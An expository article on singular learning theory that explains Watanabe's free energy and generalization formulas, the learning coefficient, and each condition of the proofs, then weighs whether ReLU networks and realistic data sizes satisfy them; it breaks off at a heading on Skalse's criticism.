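# Do the conditions of Watanabe's singular learning theorems hold for ReLU networks and modern training data?

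## What Watanabe's theorems say about learning in singular models

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings make the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe, then at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, founded it at the end of the 1990s using tools from algebraic geometry, and neural networks were among its first examples. Its central theorems describe how fast a Bayesian learner improves as data accumulate. In classical statistics, this rate depends on d/2, where d is the number of parameters. These theorems replace d/2 with the learning coefficient λ, which reflects the geometry of the set of best parameters and can be far smaller than d/2.

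### Models, posteriors and two measures of success

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter w in a set W, where w is a list of d real numbers. A neural network becomes a statistical model when its output is treated as a noisy prediction. For regression, the usual choice is to model the observed y as the network's output plus Gaussian noise, with w as the list of weights. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses this model. The data X1, …, Xn come from an unknown true distribution q(x), which is realizable if some parameter reproduces it exactly.

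A Bayesian learner starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameters, and reweights it by how well each parameter fits the data. The result is the posterior, a density proportional to φ(w) p(X1|w) ⋯ p(Xn|w). To predict a new data point, the learner averages p(x|w) over the posterior instead of choosing a single best w. This average is the posterior predictive distribution.

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model and prior together assign to the sample:

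F_n = −log ∫ p(X1|w) ⋯ p(Xn|w) φ(w) dw

A low value means that the model, including its prior, predicted the data well, and statisticians use it to compare models. The Bayes generalization error measures how well the model predicts fresh data. It is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the predictive distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over x drawn from q, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

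*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (Watanabe, 2024) shows that the expected generalization error equals the expected increase in free energy from n to n+1 data points, minus the entropy of q, which is constant. This follows because the predictive probability of the next point is the marginal likelihood of n+1 points divided by that of the first n. We can therefore learn a good deal about how prediction improves from how F_n grows.

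One more function is necessary. Write L(w) for the average of −log p(X|w) over the true distribution and L_n(w) for the same average over the n data points. Let w0 be a parameter that minimizes L. Then

K(w) = L(w) − L(w0)

is the average log-likelihood gap between the best distribution in the model and the one at w. It is never negative. The parameters at which it is zero form the optimal set W0. When q is realizable, K(w) is simply the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p(x|w).

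### Why networks are singular

Classical theory covers regular models, in which different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite. This matrix measures how strongly the log-probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameter, and it is degenerate if some direction of change has no first-order effect. A model that lacks either property is singular. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, observes that layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules are enough to make a model singular, so singular models include mixture models and hidden Markov models as well as neural networks.

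The smallest two-layer example is y = abx + noise, where the noise is standard Gaussian and x has mean square 1. This is a network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no activation function. Only the product ab affects the output, so doubling a and halving b doesn't change it. The Fisher information matrix has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries ab, so its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 at every parameter.

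If y is pure noise, independent of x, then K(a,b) = a²b²/2 and W0 consists of the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. If the true slope were some nonzero c, W0 would be the hyperbola ab = c, which is a smooth curve. A statistician could then change coordinates, use ab as the one parameter that matters and discard the redundant direction. This does not work where the axes cross, because W0 has no single direction there to discard.

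Modern networks contain the same structure on a larger scale. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way of fine-tuning large models, engineers freeze a weight matrix and train only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) analyses LoRA as a singular model, and with 1×1 matrices the correction is the product ab. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the typical case in a full network, where a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero and its incoming weights can therefore take any values without affecting the network's output. This corresponds to the axis b = 0, where a can take any value. For feedforward networks with the ReLU activation max(0, x), Murfet and colleagues show that the Fisher information matrix is degenerate at all nontrivial weight vectors, so such networks are normally singular.

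### Counting the nearly optimal parameters

The learning coefficient comes from a question about volume. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the set of parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and what matters is the rate. Suppose that K is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own convergent Taylor series, and that the prior is smooth and positive. Then

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

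for some constant c > 0. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, always a positive rational number, and the integer m, between 1 and d, is its multiplicity. Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, describes it as a generalized dimension of the set where K is zero. A small λ means that nearly optimal parameters are plentiful.

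If K = w² and the prior is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, then w² ≤ ε holds for |w| ≤ √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. The prior density is 1/2, so V(ε) = √ε, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. With d parameters and K equal to the sum of their squares, the interval becomes a ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2, which is the regular case.

Now take K = a²b², the product model without its factor of 1/2 (constant factors do not affect λ), with a uniform prior on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. Write s = √ε, so that the condition reads |ab| ≤ s. By symmetry one quadrant is enough. For a between 0 and s, every b up to 1 qualifies, which contributes an area of s. For a between s and 1, b can go up to s/a, and the integral of s/a over that range is s log(1/s). The quadrant holds s(1 + log(1/s)) in all, out of an area of 1, so

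V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

The exponent is still 1/2 with two parameters, but one logarithm now appears, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A general rule in Ferry and colleagues gives the same answer without integration. When K is a product of two factors in separate variables, its λ is the smaller of the two factors' values, and if those are equal, the factors' multiplicities add.

The table compares these cases with K = a²b⁴, whose exponent *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses as an illustration. The last column gives the share of the prior that lies within ε = 0.0001 of optimal, for uniform priors on the same interval and square.

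| K | λ | m | V(0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 0.00008 |
| a²b² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.056 |
| a²b⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.19 |

The loss functions a² + b² and a²b² both have two parameters, but the nearly optimal region, where the loss is below ε, is much larger for the second. With a and b between −1 and 1, it is about 700 times larger at ε = 0.0001 and about 10,000 times larger at ε = 0.000001.

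### The two formulas

Volume governs learning for a simple reason. Relative to w0, the likelihood of n data points at w is roughly exp(−nK(w)). This is close to 1 where K(w) is below 1/n and negligible where K(w) is much larger, so n data points cannot separate parameters whose K is under about 1/n. The marginal likelihood is then roughly exp(−nL_n(w0)) times V(1/n). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's first formula:

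F_n = nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1)

Here O_p(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. The shortcut ignores the random fluctuations of the log-likelihood around nK(w), and much of the actual proof is about controlling those fluctuations.

In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to the one behind the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models that adds a penalty of ½ log n for each parameter. In the product model with n = 10,000 and no true relation between x and y, the BIC penalty for the two parameters is 9.2, while the singular formula gives 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4. For a network with millions of weights, the BIC penalty would nearly always count against the network. Murfet and colleagues call applying BIC this way a mathematical error, because the approximation behind it holds only for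 regular models.

The second formula concerns prediction:

expected Bayes generalization error = λ/n + o(1/n)

where o(1/n) is a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/n. If q is not realizable, the error also contains the fixed gap between q and the best distribution in the model, and λ/n is the excess over that gap. The regular counterpart is d/(2n). The link between the two formulas is the one given earlier: if F_n grows like λ log n, then one more data point raises it by about λ/n. This step needs some care, because a bounded remainder in F_n can still jump by more than 1/n between one sample size and the next. In an early statement of the theorem Watanabe, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, therefore derived λ/n only on the proviso that the error has an asymptotic expansion at all. The derivation in Watanabe's 2022 review works from the posterior directly and does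 without the proviso.

The early paper also includes an example network with two tanh hidden units, four weights a, b, c and d, and output a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx). The true function is again zero. Near the origin K behaves like (ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)², and Watanabe resolved this singularity by an explicit change of coordinates to find λ = 2/3 and m = 1. A regular model with four parameters has λ = 2, so to leading order it needs three times as much data to reach the same error.

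λ depends on the true function as well as the network. In a regular model λ is d/2 for every q, but in a singular model it varies with q. The multiplicity m can vary too. In y = abx + noise, m is 2 if the true slope is zero and 1 if it is nonzero. Since q is unknown in practice, researchers can't determine λ from the architecture alone, and for large networks they estimate it by sampling.

### The coefficient at a single point

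λ describes the whole parameter set, but Lau and colleagues define a version for one trained network. Their definition uses a local minimum v of L and a closed ball around v that contains no parameter with a lower loss. The volume of the points in the ball whose loss exceeds L(v) by less than ε follows the same law as V(ε), with its own multiplicity m(v) and its own exponent λ(v), called the local learning coefficient (LLC). When m(v) = 1, halving an already small ε means that specifying the region takes about λ(v) more bits. The LLC doesn't depend on the ball's exact size if the ball is small enough, and *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) records that analytic changes of coordinates leave the value at an interior point unchanged.

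The function K = a²b⁴ shows how the LLC can vary within one optimal set. Away from the origin, K behaves like a² near the axis a = 0, where b is nearly constant, so the LLC there is 1/2. Near the axis b = 0, K behaves like b⁴ and the LLC is 1/4. The global λ is the smallest of the local values, here 1/4. The parameters on both axes fit the truth equally well, but the posterior mass near the axis b = 0 is larger than the mass near a = 0 by a factor of order n^(1/4).

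When v is at least as degenerate as every other minimizer in its ball, the free energy of the ball alone follows the first formula, with λ(v) and m(v) in place of λ and m. By the argument in Watanabe's 2024 review, the posterior for a given n concentrates in the region of parameter space with the smallest nL + λ log n. It can therefore concentrate first in a region with a slightly higher loss and a smaller λ, then shift to one with a lower loss and a larger λ as n grows. If the losses differ by 0.001 and the values of λ by 5, the shift occurs near n = 55,000. Watanabe calls this shift a phase transition.

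All of these results concern Bayesian posteriors, whereas in practice networks are trained by gradient descent, which returns a single weight vector. Even within statistics, using a single parameter instead of the posterior can change the error. Murfet and colleagues report that the error of the maximum likelihood estimate is C/n, where the constant C equals d/2 in regular models but is generally larger than λ in singular ones.

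### The conditions

The formulas describe the limit in which n grows while the model, the prior and q stay fixed. The conditions listed below follow Watanabe's 2012 paper. The last one relaxes the early paper's requirement that q be realizable.

1. The data points are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): each comes separately from the one distribution q.
2. The parameter set W is compact, that is, closed and bounded. It has a nonempty interior, and finitely many analytic inequalities mark out its boundary.
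3. The average loss L has a minimizer in the interior of W, and all its minimizers give the same distribution.
4. The prior is the product of a nonnegative analytic function and a positive, infinitely differentiable one.
5. The log density ratio f(x,w) = log(p(x|w0)/p(x|w)) is analytic in w on an open set that contains W. Its Taylor series in w must converge in the norm built from the s-th moment under q, for some s of at least 6.
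6. The ratio has relatively finite variance: near the optimal set, the mean of f(x,w)² is at most a constant times K(w).

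## What each condition does in the proof

Watanabe's proof first sets aside the part of the free energy that needs no work. Let K_n(w) be the average of the log density ratio f(X_i, w) over the n data points, so that K_n is the sample version of K. Then

F_n = nL_n(w0) − log ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw

and only the integral remains to be understood. Its exponent has a fixed part and a random part:

nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) ξ_n(w)

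The fluctuation ξ_n(w) is the sum of K(w) − f(X_i, w) over the data, divided by √(nK(w)). Its mean is zero wherever K(w) is positive.

Each part has its own difficulty, as Watanabe explains in his 2022 review. The volume V(ε) is hard to measure because K has no quadratic approximation near a singularity. The fluctuation has the form 0/0 at every point of the optimal set, which is where the posterior ends up. The proof first deals with the volume, which depends only on K, the prior and W, and not on the data. It then deals with the fluctuation, which depends on f and on how the data arise. A theorem that relaxes one condition may repair only one of these two parts.

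### The volume half

Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities (1964) applies to any analytic K that is not identically zero. It supplies a change of coordinates w = g(u) under which K becomes a product. The new coordinates come in patches called charts, and in each chart

K(g(u)) = u1^(2k1) ⋯ ud^(2kd)

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u1^h1 ⋯ ud^hd|

Here |g′(u)| is the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which g scales volume. The k_j and h_j are nonnegative integers, and b is a positive function. The map g is one-to-one away from the optimal set, but it can map a whole curve or surface to a single point in that set.

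The simplest example is K = a² + b². Substituting a = u1 and b = u1u2 gives K = u1²(1 + u2²), with Jacobian |u1|. The factor 1 + u2² is positive, so a rescaling absorbs it. The origin becomes the line u1 = 0, with one point for each slope u2 = b/a. A second chart, with a and b swapped, covers the vertical direction.

Once K is a product, the exponent is easy to find. In a single coordinate where K = u^(2k) and the density is u^h, the condition K ≤ ε means that u is at most ε^(1/(2k)), and the mass up to that point is proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). The coordinate with the smallest exponent dominates as ε shrinks, so

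λ = min (h_j + 1)/(2k_j)

where the minimum runs over all charts and all coordinates. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in one chart that attain it. For a² + b² this gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which is d/2, as it should be.

In his 2012 paper Watanabe resolves a harder case, K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, which comes from a small neural network with three parameters. Four charts, with coordinates r, s and t, cover it:

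| Substitution for a, b, c | K, up to a positive factor | Jacobian | Smallest exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rt, s, t | t² | \|t\| | 1 |
| r, st, r(1−s)t | r²t² | \|rt\| | 1 |
| r, s, rs(st−1) | r²s⁴ | \|rs²\| | 3/4 |
| r, st, rst(t−1) | r²s²t⁴ | \|rst²\| | 3/4 |

In the third chart, ab + c becomes rs²t and K becomes r²s⁴(t² + 1). The coordinate s has k = 2 and h = 2, so its exponent is 3/4. Overall, λ = 3/4 and m = 1, whereas a regular model with three parameters has λ = 3/2.

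This step needs more than smoothness. The function K = exp(−1/w²), set to zero at w = 0, has derivatives of every order, but they are all zero at w = 0, so its Taylor series there does not reproduce it. With a uniform prior between −1 and 1, V(ε) = 1/√(log(1/ε)), which shrinks more slowly than any power of ε. No positive λ therefore exists, and the penalty in the free energy grows like ½ log log n instead of λ log n. Analyticity rules out such flat functions and is sufficient for this step, but weaker conditions can replace it.

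The prior enters through the exponents h_j. If the prior is positive at the optimum, these exponents come from the Jacobian alone. A prior that vanishes there raises them. For example, when K = w², a prior proportional to w² raises h from 0 to 2 and λ from 1/2 to 3/2. The factor of the prior that vanishes must be analytic so that the same resolution can turn it into a product too.

Compactness keeps the list of exponents finite. The map g pulls compact sets back to compact sets, so finitely many charts cover the preimage of W and the integral over W becomes a finite sum. λ is then the minimum of a finite list of positive numbers. On an unbounded W, the list could be infinite, with entries that approach zero. The loss might also approach its lowest value without reaching it, leaving no w0 to expand around.

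But a compact W has a boundary, which can affect λ. In the model y = abx + noise with a nonzero true slope, the optimal parameters form a hyperbola that extends to infinity, so the boundary of every compact W must cross it. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* makes the same point about polynomial networks in general, because their weights can be rescaled without limit. The crossing doesn't change λ as long as the most degenerate optimal parameters also occur in the interior of W. If they occur only on the boundary, λ depends on the boundary's shape. For example, if K = a² + b² and W is the region where 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ b ≤ a³, V(ε) is proportional to ε², so λ is 2 instead of 1. The second condition defines W by analytic inequalities, so the resolution can be applied to the boundary along with K.

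One loose end remains. A single K has infinitely many resolutions, and λ should not depend on which one a mathematician happens to pick. The zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

settles this, because its definition does not involve u. In resolved coordinates, the leading part of each chart's integral is a product of factors 1/(2k_j z + h_j + 1), up to a constant. The function therefore extends to the whole complex plane apart from poles at negative rational numbers. The largest pole is −λ and its order is m, whatever the resolution.

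The zeta function also gives the volume law. It is the Mellin transform of the density of prior mass at each value t of K. Inverting the transform turns a pole of order m at −λ into a density proportional to t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) for small t, and integrating that density from 0 to ε gives V(ε). For K = a²b² with a and b between 0 and 1, ζ(z) = 1/(2z+1)², which has a double pole at −1/2. The density is then ¼ t^(−1/2) log(1/t), which integrates to the same V(ε) found earlier by direct integration.

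The volume half already gives something useful about learning. The volume law implies that ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw behaves like a constant times (log n)^(m−1)/n^λ. Since minus the logarithm of such an integral is a concave function of the exponent's negative, Jensen's inequality gives

E[F_n] ≤ nL(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1)

The only condition this bound places on the data is that each X_i has distribution q. The data points need not be independent, and f need not be analytic as long as K is. So if the conditions of the second half fail, the expected free energy can fall below Watanabe's formula, but it can exceed it by at most a bounded amount.

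### The fluctuation half

The 0/0 problem appears even in a regular model. Suppose each data point is a pair (x, y) of independent standard Gaussian variables, and the model gives them means a and b. Then K = (a² + b²)/2 and K − f = ax + by. Dividing by √K gives √2(x cos θ + y sin θ), where θ is the angle of (a, b). The limit at the origin is different for each direction of approach, so ξ_n has no value there.

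Resolution also fixes this. In the coordinates a = u1 and b = u1u2, each direction corresponds to its own point on the line u1 = 0. In these coordinates f equals u1 times (u1(1 + u2²)/2 − x − u2y), and dividing by the square root of K cancels the factor u1.

To do the same in general, the proof must show that f always contains the right factor. Write u^k for the product u1^k1 ⋯ ud^kd, so that K = u^(2k). By relatively finite variance, the mean of f² is then at most a constant times u^(2k). An analytic function that is this small near u^k = 0 must be divisible by u^k, so

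f(x, g(u)) = u^k a(x, u)

for some function a that is analytic in u. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, stresses that this step needs both the variance bound and the resolution. After the division, the fluctuation is

ξ_n(u) = (1/√n) Σ (u^k − a(X_i, u))

which makes sense on the optimal set too.

The proof therefore uses the fifth condition, that f is analytic in w, in two places. The volume half needs K, the average of f over x, to be analytic, and the division by u^k needs f to be analytic before averaging. K can be analytic even when f is not, because an average is often smoother than the functions being averaged. In a ReLU network, f has kinks in w for a given x, while K may have milder kinks or none. A theorem that proves the volume law for such a K does not prove the division step.

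The i.i.d. condition makes ξ_n(u), at each u, a sum of n independent, identically distributed terms with mean zero, divided by √n, so by the central limit theorem it is Gaussian in the limit. The proof also needs the whole random function to converge at once, so that its largest value over all u stays bounded in probability. The moment requirement on f is used to prove this. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) interprets the covariance of the limiting Gaussian process as a generalized Fisher information matrix that remains useful where the ordinary matrix is degenerate.

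The moment requirement is the least troublesome condition. Troiani and Murfet's *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the free energy theorem with second moments instead of sixth, though it also requires control of the largest value of |f| over a complex neighbourhood of W. Its models assign probabilities to bit-strings of a fixed length, so there are finitely many outcomes. The function f is then bounded if it is continuous on a compact W, so all its moments exist. The same holds for a language model that predicts tokens from contexts of limited length, provided it never gives probability zero to a token that can occur.

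Identical sampling, unlike independence, ensures that one function K, with one optimal set, describes every data point. By de Finetti's theorem, data whose order carries no information are independent and identically distributed given the underlying q.

### Putting the halves together

The region far from the optimal set, where K is above some fixed ε, contributes an exponentially small amount to the integral, because the exponent −nK_n there is at most −nε plus a random term of order √n. This step uses compactness again, so that a single random bound holds for all of W.

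Near the optimal set, substitute t = nK(g(u)) = nu^(2k). The integral becomes, to leading order,

((log n)^(m−1) / n^λ) × ∫ t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ_n(u)) dt du*

where du* is a measure on the resolved optimal set, concentrated where the minimum λ is attained. The sample size appears explicitly only in front of the integral, and it got there through the volume law. The noise appears only inside, and because ξ_n stays bounded in probability, the logarithm of the integral does too. Taking minus the logarithm of the whole expression gives the free energy formula.

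The O_p(1) remainder thus comes from the noise. Levine notes that in a regular model it converges to a constant minus half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. In a singular model, the limit depends on a Gaussian process over the whole resolved set and generally does not have that form.

The formula for the generalization error relies more on the Gaussian limit. For a given sample, the excess loss is (λ + A/2 − B/2)/n to leading order, where A measures how much the posterior has fit the noise in the sample and B is the rescaled spread of the log density ratio over the posterior. Watanabe's review shows that A and B have the same expectation, using an integration by parts that is valid for Gaussian processes. The expected excess loss reduces to λ/n, to leading order, only because these expectations are equal.

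This identity holds only for the covariance that independent data produce. If dependence between data points increased the covariance while leaving ξ_n bounded, the λ log n term in the free energy would remain, but A and B would no longer cancel and the error would not be λ/n.

### When the truth lies outside the model

In plain terms, relatively finite variance requires the loss to rise at least as fast as the model's predictions change. Watanabe's 2010 paper states the condition in nearly this form. Let p0 be the optimal distribution and D(w) the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p0 to p(x|w). The pair of true distribution and model is renormalizable if K(w) is at least a positive constant times D(w) near the optimal set. Under Watanabe's other assumptions, renormalizability implies the variance bound.

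If q is realizable, then p0 = q and K = D, so the condition holds. The variance bound then follows from a short calculation. Because p(x|w) integrates to 1, the mean of exp(−f) under q is 1, so K, the mean of f, is also the mean of f + exp(−f) − 1. This expression is close to f²/2 for small f, so the mean of f² is about 2K. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* gives an exact version for polynomial networks, where Graziani assumes that the output coefficients are observed with Gaussian noise. The mean of f² is then K(2 + K), which on a compact W is at most K(2 + max K). The other conditions also hold for this model, so the theorem applies in full to this singular network.

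The condition also holds when the model is regular at q, realizable or not, because K then grows quadratically in every direction. The risky combination is a singular model and an unrealizable truth. Regression with Gaussian noise of variance 1 shows what can happen. Let h_w be the network's function, h_0 the best one available and h the true one. Expanding the squares gives

K(w) = ½‖h_w − h_0‖² + ⟨h_w − h_0, h_0 − h⟩

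with norms and products averaged over inputs. The first term measures how much the predictions change, and it controls the variance of f when the functions are bounded. If h_0 = h, the second term is zero. If the functions the network can represent form a convex set, the second term is never negative. But these functions do not generally form a convex set, and where the set curves around the truth, the second term can cancel most of the first.

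Watanabe's 2010 counterexample is the simplest case of such curving. The true distribution is a standard Gaussian in the plane, centred at the origin. The model has one parameter, a, and consists of unit Gaussians centred at (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The squared distance of this centre from the origin is 1 + a⁴, so K = a⁴/2 and the best parameter is a = 0. Near that point the centres follow the unit circle very closely, so the mean square of f grows at order a² while the loss rises only at order a⁴. The mean square of f is about 200 times K at a = 0.1 and about 20,000 times K at a = 0.01.

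The volume half of the proof still holds here, since K is analytic. V(ε) is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. But the learning curve does not follow λ/n, because the exponent in the integral contains a noise term of order √n·a as well as the restoring term na⁴/2. The two terms balance when a is of order n^(−1/6), so the posterior concentrates around a random point where K is of order n^(−2/3), far above 1/n. Watanabe finds that all the usual Bayesian losses then differ from L(w0) by amounts of order n^(−2/3).

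For the ordinary posterior, the predictive loss is below L(w0) because the predictive distribution averages over centres along an arc. Their average lies inside the circle, nearer the truth than any single member of the model. So prediction need not be worse when the condition fails, but we can no longer use λ to predict the learning curve.

### When the optimal distribution is not unique

The variance condition fails if two optimal parameters give different distributions. At the second parameter, K is zero, but f, which compares the second distribution with the first, is not. The mean square of f is therefore positive, and no constant multiple of K can bound it. Troiani and Murfet remark that relatively finite variance forces all optimal parameters to give the same distribution, so the uniqueness requirement in the third condition follows from the sixth.

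The problem arises only when distinct functions fit equally well. Symmetries that leave the network's function unchanged, such as a swap of two hidden units, don't cause it. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) give an example with a single sigmoid unit, σ(ax + b), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*. The true function on the interval from −2 to 2 rises from 0 to 1, stays flat, and falls back to 0. One sigmoid can match the rise or the fall but not both, and the mirror-image parameters (a, b) = (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71) fit equally well.

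For finitely many optimal distributions, with the variance condition holding around each, they prove that

E[F_n] = nL(w0) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂−1) log log n + O(1)

where λ̂ and m̂ are averages of the local values, weighted by how often each optimum fits the sample best. The new term arises because the optima have the same expected loss but different losses on a given sample, with total differences of order √n. The marginal likelihood follows whichever optimum is luckier. With two optima, μ is the standard deviation of the log ratio of their densities divided by √(2π).

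The sigmoid example was simulated with n = 100 to 600 data points, averaging over at least 10,000 samples at each n. The gap between the measured free energy and the formula without its O(1) term stayed roughly constant. This agrees with the theorem, although the range of n is narrow.

If the generalization loss has an asymptotic expansion, it is L(w0) − μ/(2√n) to leading order. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute the μ/(2√n) reduction to the posterior concentrating on the optimum that fits the sample better. That explains the reduction in the free energy, which is computed on the sample itself, but both optima have the same loss on fresh data, so concentrating on one of them doesn't lower the generalization loss. The reduction comes from samples that both optima fit almost equally well. For these samples, the posterior mixes the two distributions, and the mixture predicts better than either.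 Such samples occur with probability of order 1/√n, which accounts for the rate.

Exact ties must be rare in real data, but approximate ties can be indistinguishable from exact ones until n is large. If the expected losses of two solutions differ by δ and their log ratio has standard deviation s per data point, noise hides the difference until n is around (s/δ)², which is a million data points when s = 1 and δ = 0.001.

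The table lists the conditions in the order in which the proof uses them.

| Condition | Step in the proof | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| K is analytic | Volume: resolution turns K into a product | The guarantee that V(ε) follows a power law with some λ > 0 |
| The prior is analytic times smooth and positive | Volume: prior times Jacobian becomes a product | The formula for λ in terms of h_j and k_j |
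| W is compact with an analytic boundary | Volume: finitely many charts and an attained optimum. Fluctuation: one noise bound for all of W | Possibly w0 itself, a positive λ, or control of distant parameters |
| A minimizer lies in the interior | Volume: local exponents do not depend on the boundary there | λ may depend on the boundary's shape |
| f is analytic in w | Fluctuation: division of f by u^k | A well-defined ξ_n on the optimal set, even if the volume law holds |
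| f has finite moments | Fluctuation: ξ_n converges as a whole function | The uniform bound on the noise |
| Relatively finite variance | Fluctuation: f is small enough to divide by u^k | The λ/n law; errors of order n^(−2/3) in Watanabe's example |
| All minimizers give one distribution | Fluctuation: f vanishes on the optimal set | The free energy formula, which gains a term −μ√n |
| Data are identically distributed | Both: one K describes every data point | A fixed optimal set |
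| Data are independent | Fluctuation: Gaussian limit with the right covariance | The cancellation that leaves λ/n, and possibly the bound on the noise |

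## Three views on whether the gaps matter

Networks used in practice break several of these conditions at once, and experts on the theorems disagree about how much that matters. Some expect mathematicians to repair the theorems without changing their main conclusions. Critics answer that repairs would not help, because the theorems describe what happens with more data than any training run uses. Researchers who study trained networks tend to judge the theory by whether its measurements predict anything. These positions overlap, and Daniel Murfet has defended two of them.

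### The gaps are technical

In 2020 Murfet and colleagues acknowledged that, strictly speaking, a ReLU network has no real log canonical threshold, because its K need not be analytic. But they thought the non-analyticity of ReLU was "probably not fundamental". The SiLU activation, x/(1 + e^(−τx)), is analytic and approaches ReLU as τ grows, and networks that use it do about as well on standard benchmarks. If something essential in how networks learn depended on ReLU's kink, removing the kink should have had a visible effect.

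Levine notes that modern transformers often use smooth or gated activations such as GELU and SiLU, so for many current models the activation no longer breaks the condition. Liam Carroll, who has written introductions to the theory, says "the case is really quite closed" for its account of generalization in the Bayesian setting. He thinks the open question is how that account relates to gradient descent.

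The benchmark argument shows that networks don't need the kink to perform well, but not that a ReLU network's error follows λ/n, since a smooth function can be close to ReLU at every input and still have a different λ. The argument also addresses only one condition. Murfet and colleagues assumed a compact W and a realizable truth, and listed the unrealizable case as an open problem. They suggested that the power laws seen in language-model training may be a sign of new behaviour in that case.

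### The limit lies beyond the data

Dmitry Vaintrob makes the finite-data objection in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*. He accepts that free energy governs Bayesian generalization, and accepts the sampling method that estimates a learning coefficient from a trained network. This estimate, λ̂, measures how fast the low-loss region shrinks at the level of precision set by n. He denies that λ̂ mainly reflects the geometry of a singularity "in any cases of interest". His exceptions are symmetric tasks on linear networks, shallow quadratic networks, and models with about 20 parameters.

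Vaintrob's example suits the theory. It is a tanh network with one input, 128 hidden units, no biases and 256 weights, and the true function is zero. He expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, an orthonormal basis for functions of a Gaussian input, which turns the loss into a sum of squared coefficients. The kth term in this sum decays roughly like exp(−π√k). A learner with n data points can't detect terms much smaller than 1/n, so only the terms with exp(π√k) below n matter, and λ̂ is at most half their number.

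On this account, λ̂ grows as (log n)² until it reaches its limit. Until then, the penalty for learning zero is smaller than λ log n would suggest. This doesn't contradict Watanabe's theorem, whose remainder stays bounded as n grows but can be enormous for a large network. A sampling experiment agreed with the predicted growth of λ̂, though Vaintrob warns that such sampling is hard to get right.

Vaintrob put the limiting λ at 64. If all 128 outgoing weights are zero, the incoming weights can take any value, so only 128 directions are constrained and λ ≤ 64. He took this bound to be exact. Watanabe and Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, objected, and Vaintrob withdrew the figure.

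A volume count shows how far off it was. Requiring every incoming weight to be below ε^s multiplies the prior volume by ε^(128s). The coefficient of x^k in the output is then at most of order ε^(ks). Bringing it below √ε multiplies the volume by another ε^(1/2 − ks) for each odd k below 1/(2s), while coefficients with larger k are already small enough. The total exponent is smallest at s = 1/46, where it is 5.65, so λ is at most 5.65. For two hidden units, the same count gives 2/3, which is Watanabe's exact value. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) derives an upper bound for wide networks that also grows more slowly than the width, and with one input it grows like the square root of the width.

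Vaintrob replied that the correction "doesn't change the fundamental issue". His objection fails for the 256-weight network he chose but holds for much wider ones. With λ at 64, the learner needs 128 active modes, and his bound rules out the limit until n passes about 6 × 10²¹. With λ at 5.65, 12 active modes are enough, and the bound drops to a few million data points (leaving out constant factors), the size of an ordinary dataset. But the exponent from the volume count grows like half the square root of the width. At 10,000 hidden units it is 50, and if λ is that large, the threshold is above 10¹⁹.

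Gerraty also questioned how far the example generalizes. In a two-layer linear network followed by a softmax, and in some ReLU networks, λ doesn't depend on the width once the network is wide enough, so the amount of data required to reach the limit doesn't have to grow with the width. Vaintrob agreed that linear networks have a much lower λ.

In a separate note, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob adds that exact singularities are fragile. In the model y = abx + noise, changing the true slope from zero to 0.001 removes the crossing point. But a learner with far fewer than a million data points can't distinguish the two slopes, so at realistic n its free energy still follows the geometry of the crossing axes, not the geometry that applies in the limit.

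The note gives two larger examples. In the first, a network learns addition modulo a number, and a physics-style calculation for wide networks gives a free energy whose leading coefficient is a numerical integral, whereas Watanabe's λ is always rational. The second is low-rank factorization, as in LoRA. The singular values of real weight matrices fall off gradually, roughly as a power law, with no gap that would justify treating the small ones as zero. Vaintrob reports that the singular formula then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, but he doesn't give the derivation.

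### Skalse's criticism and Forré's reply

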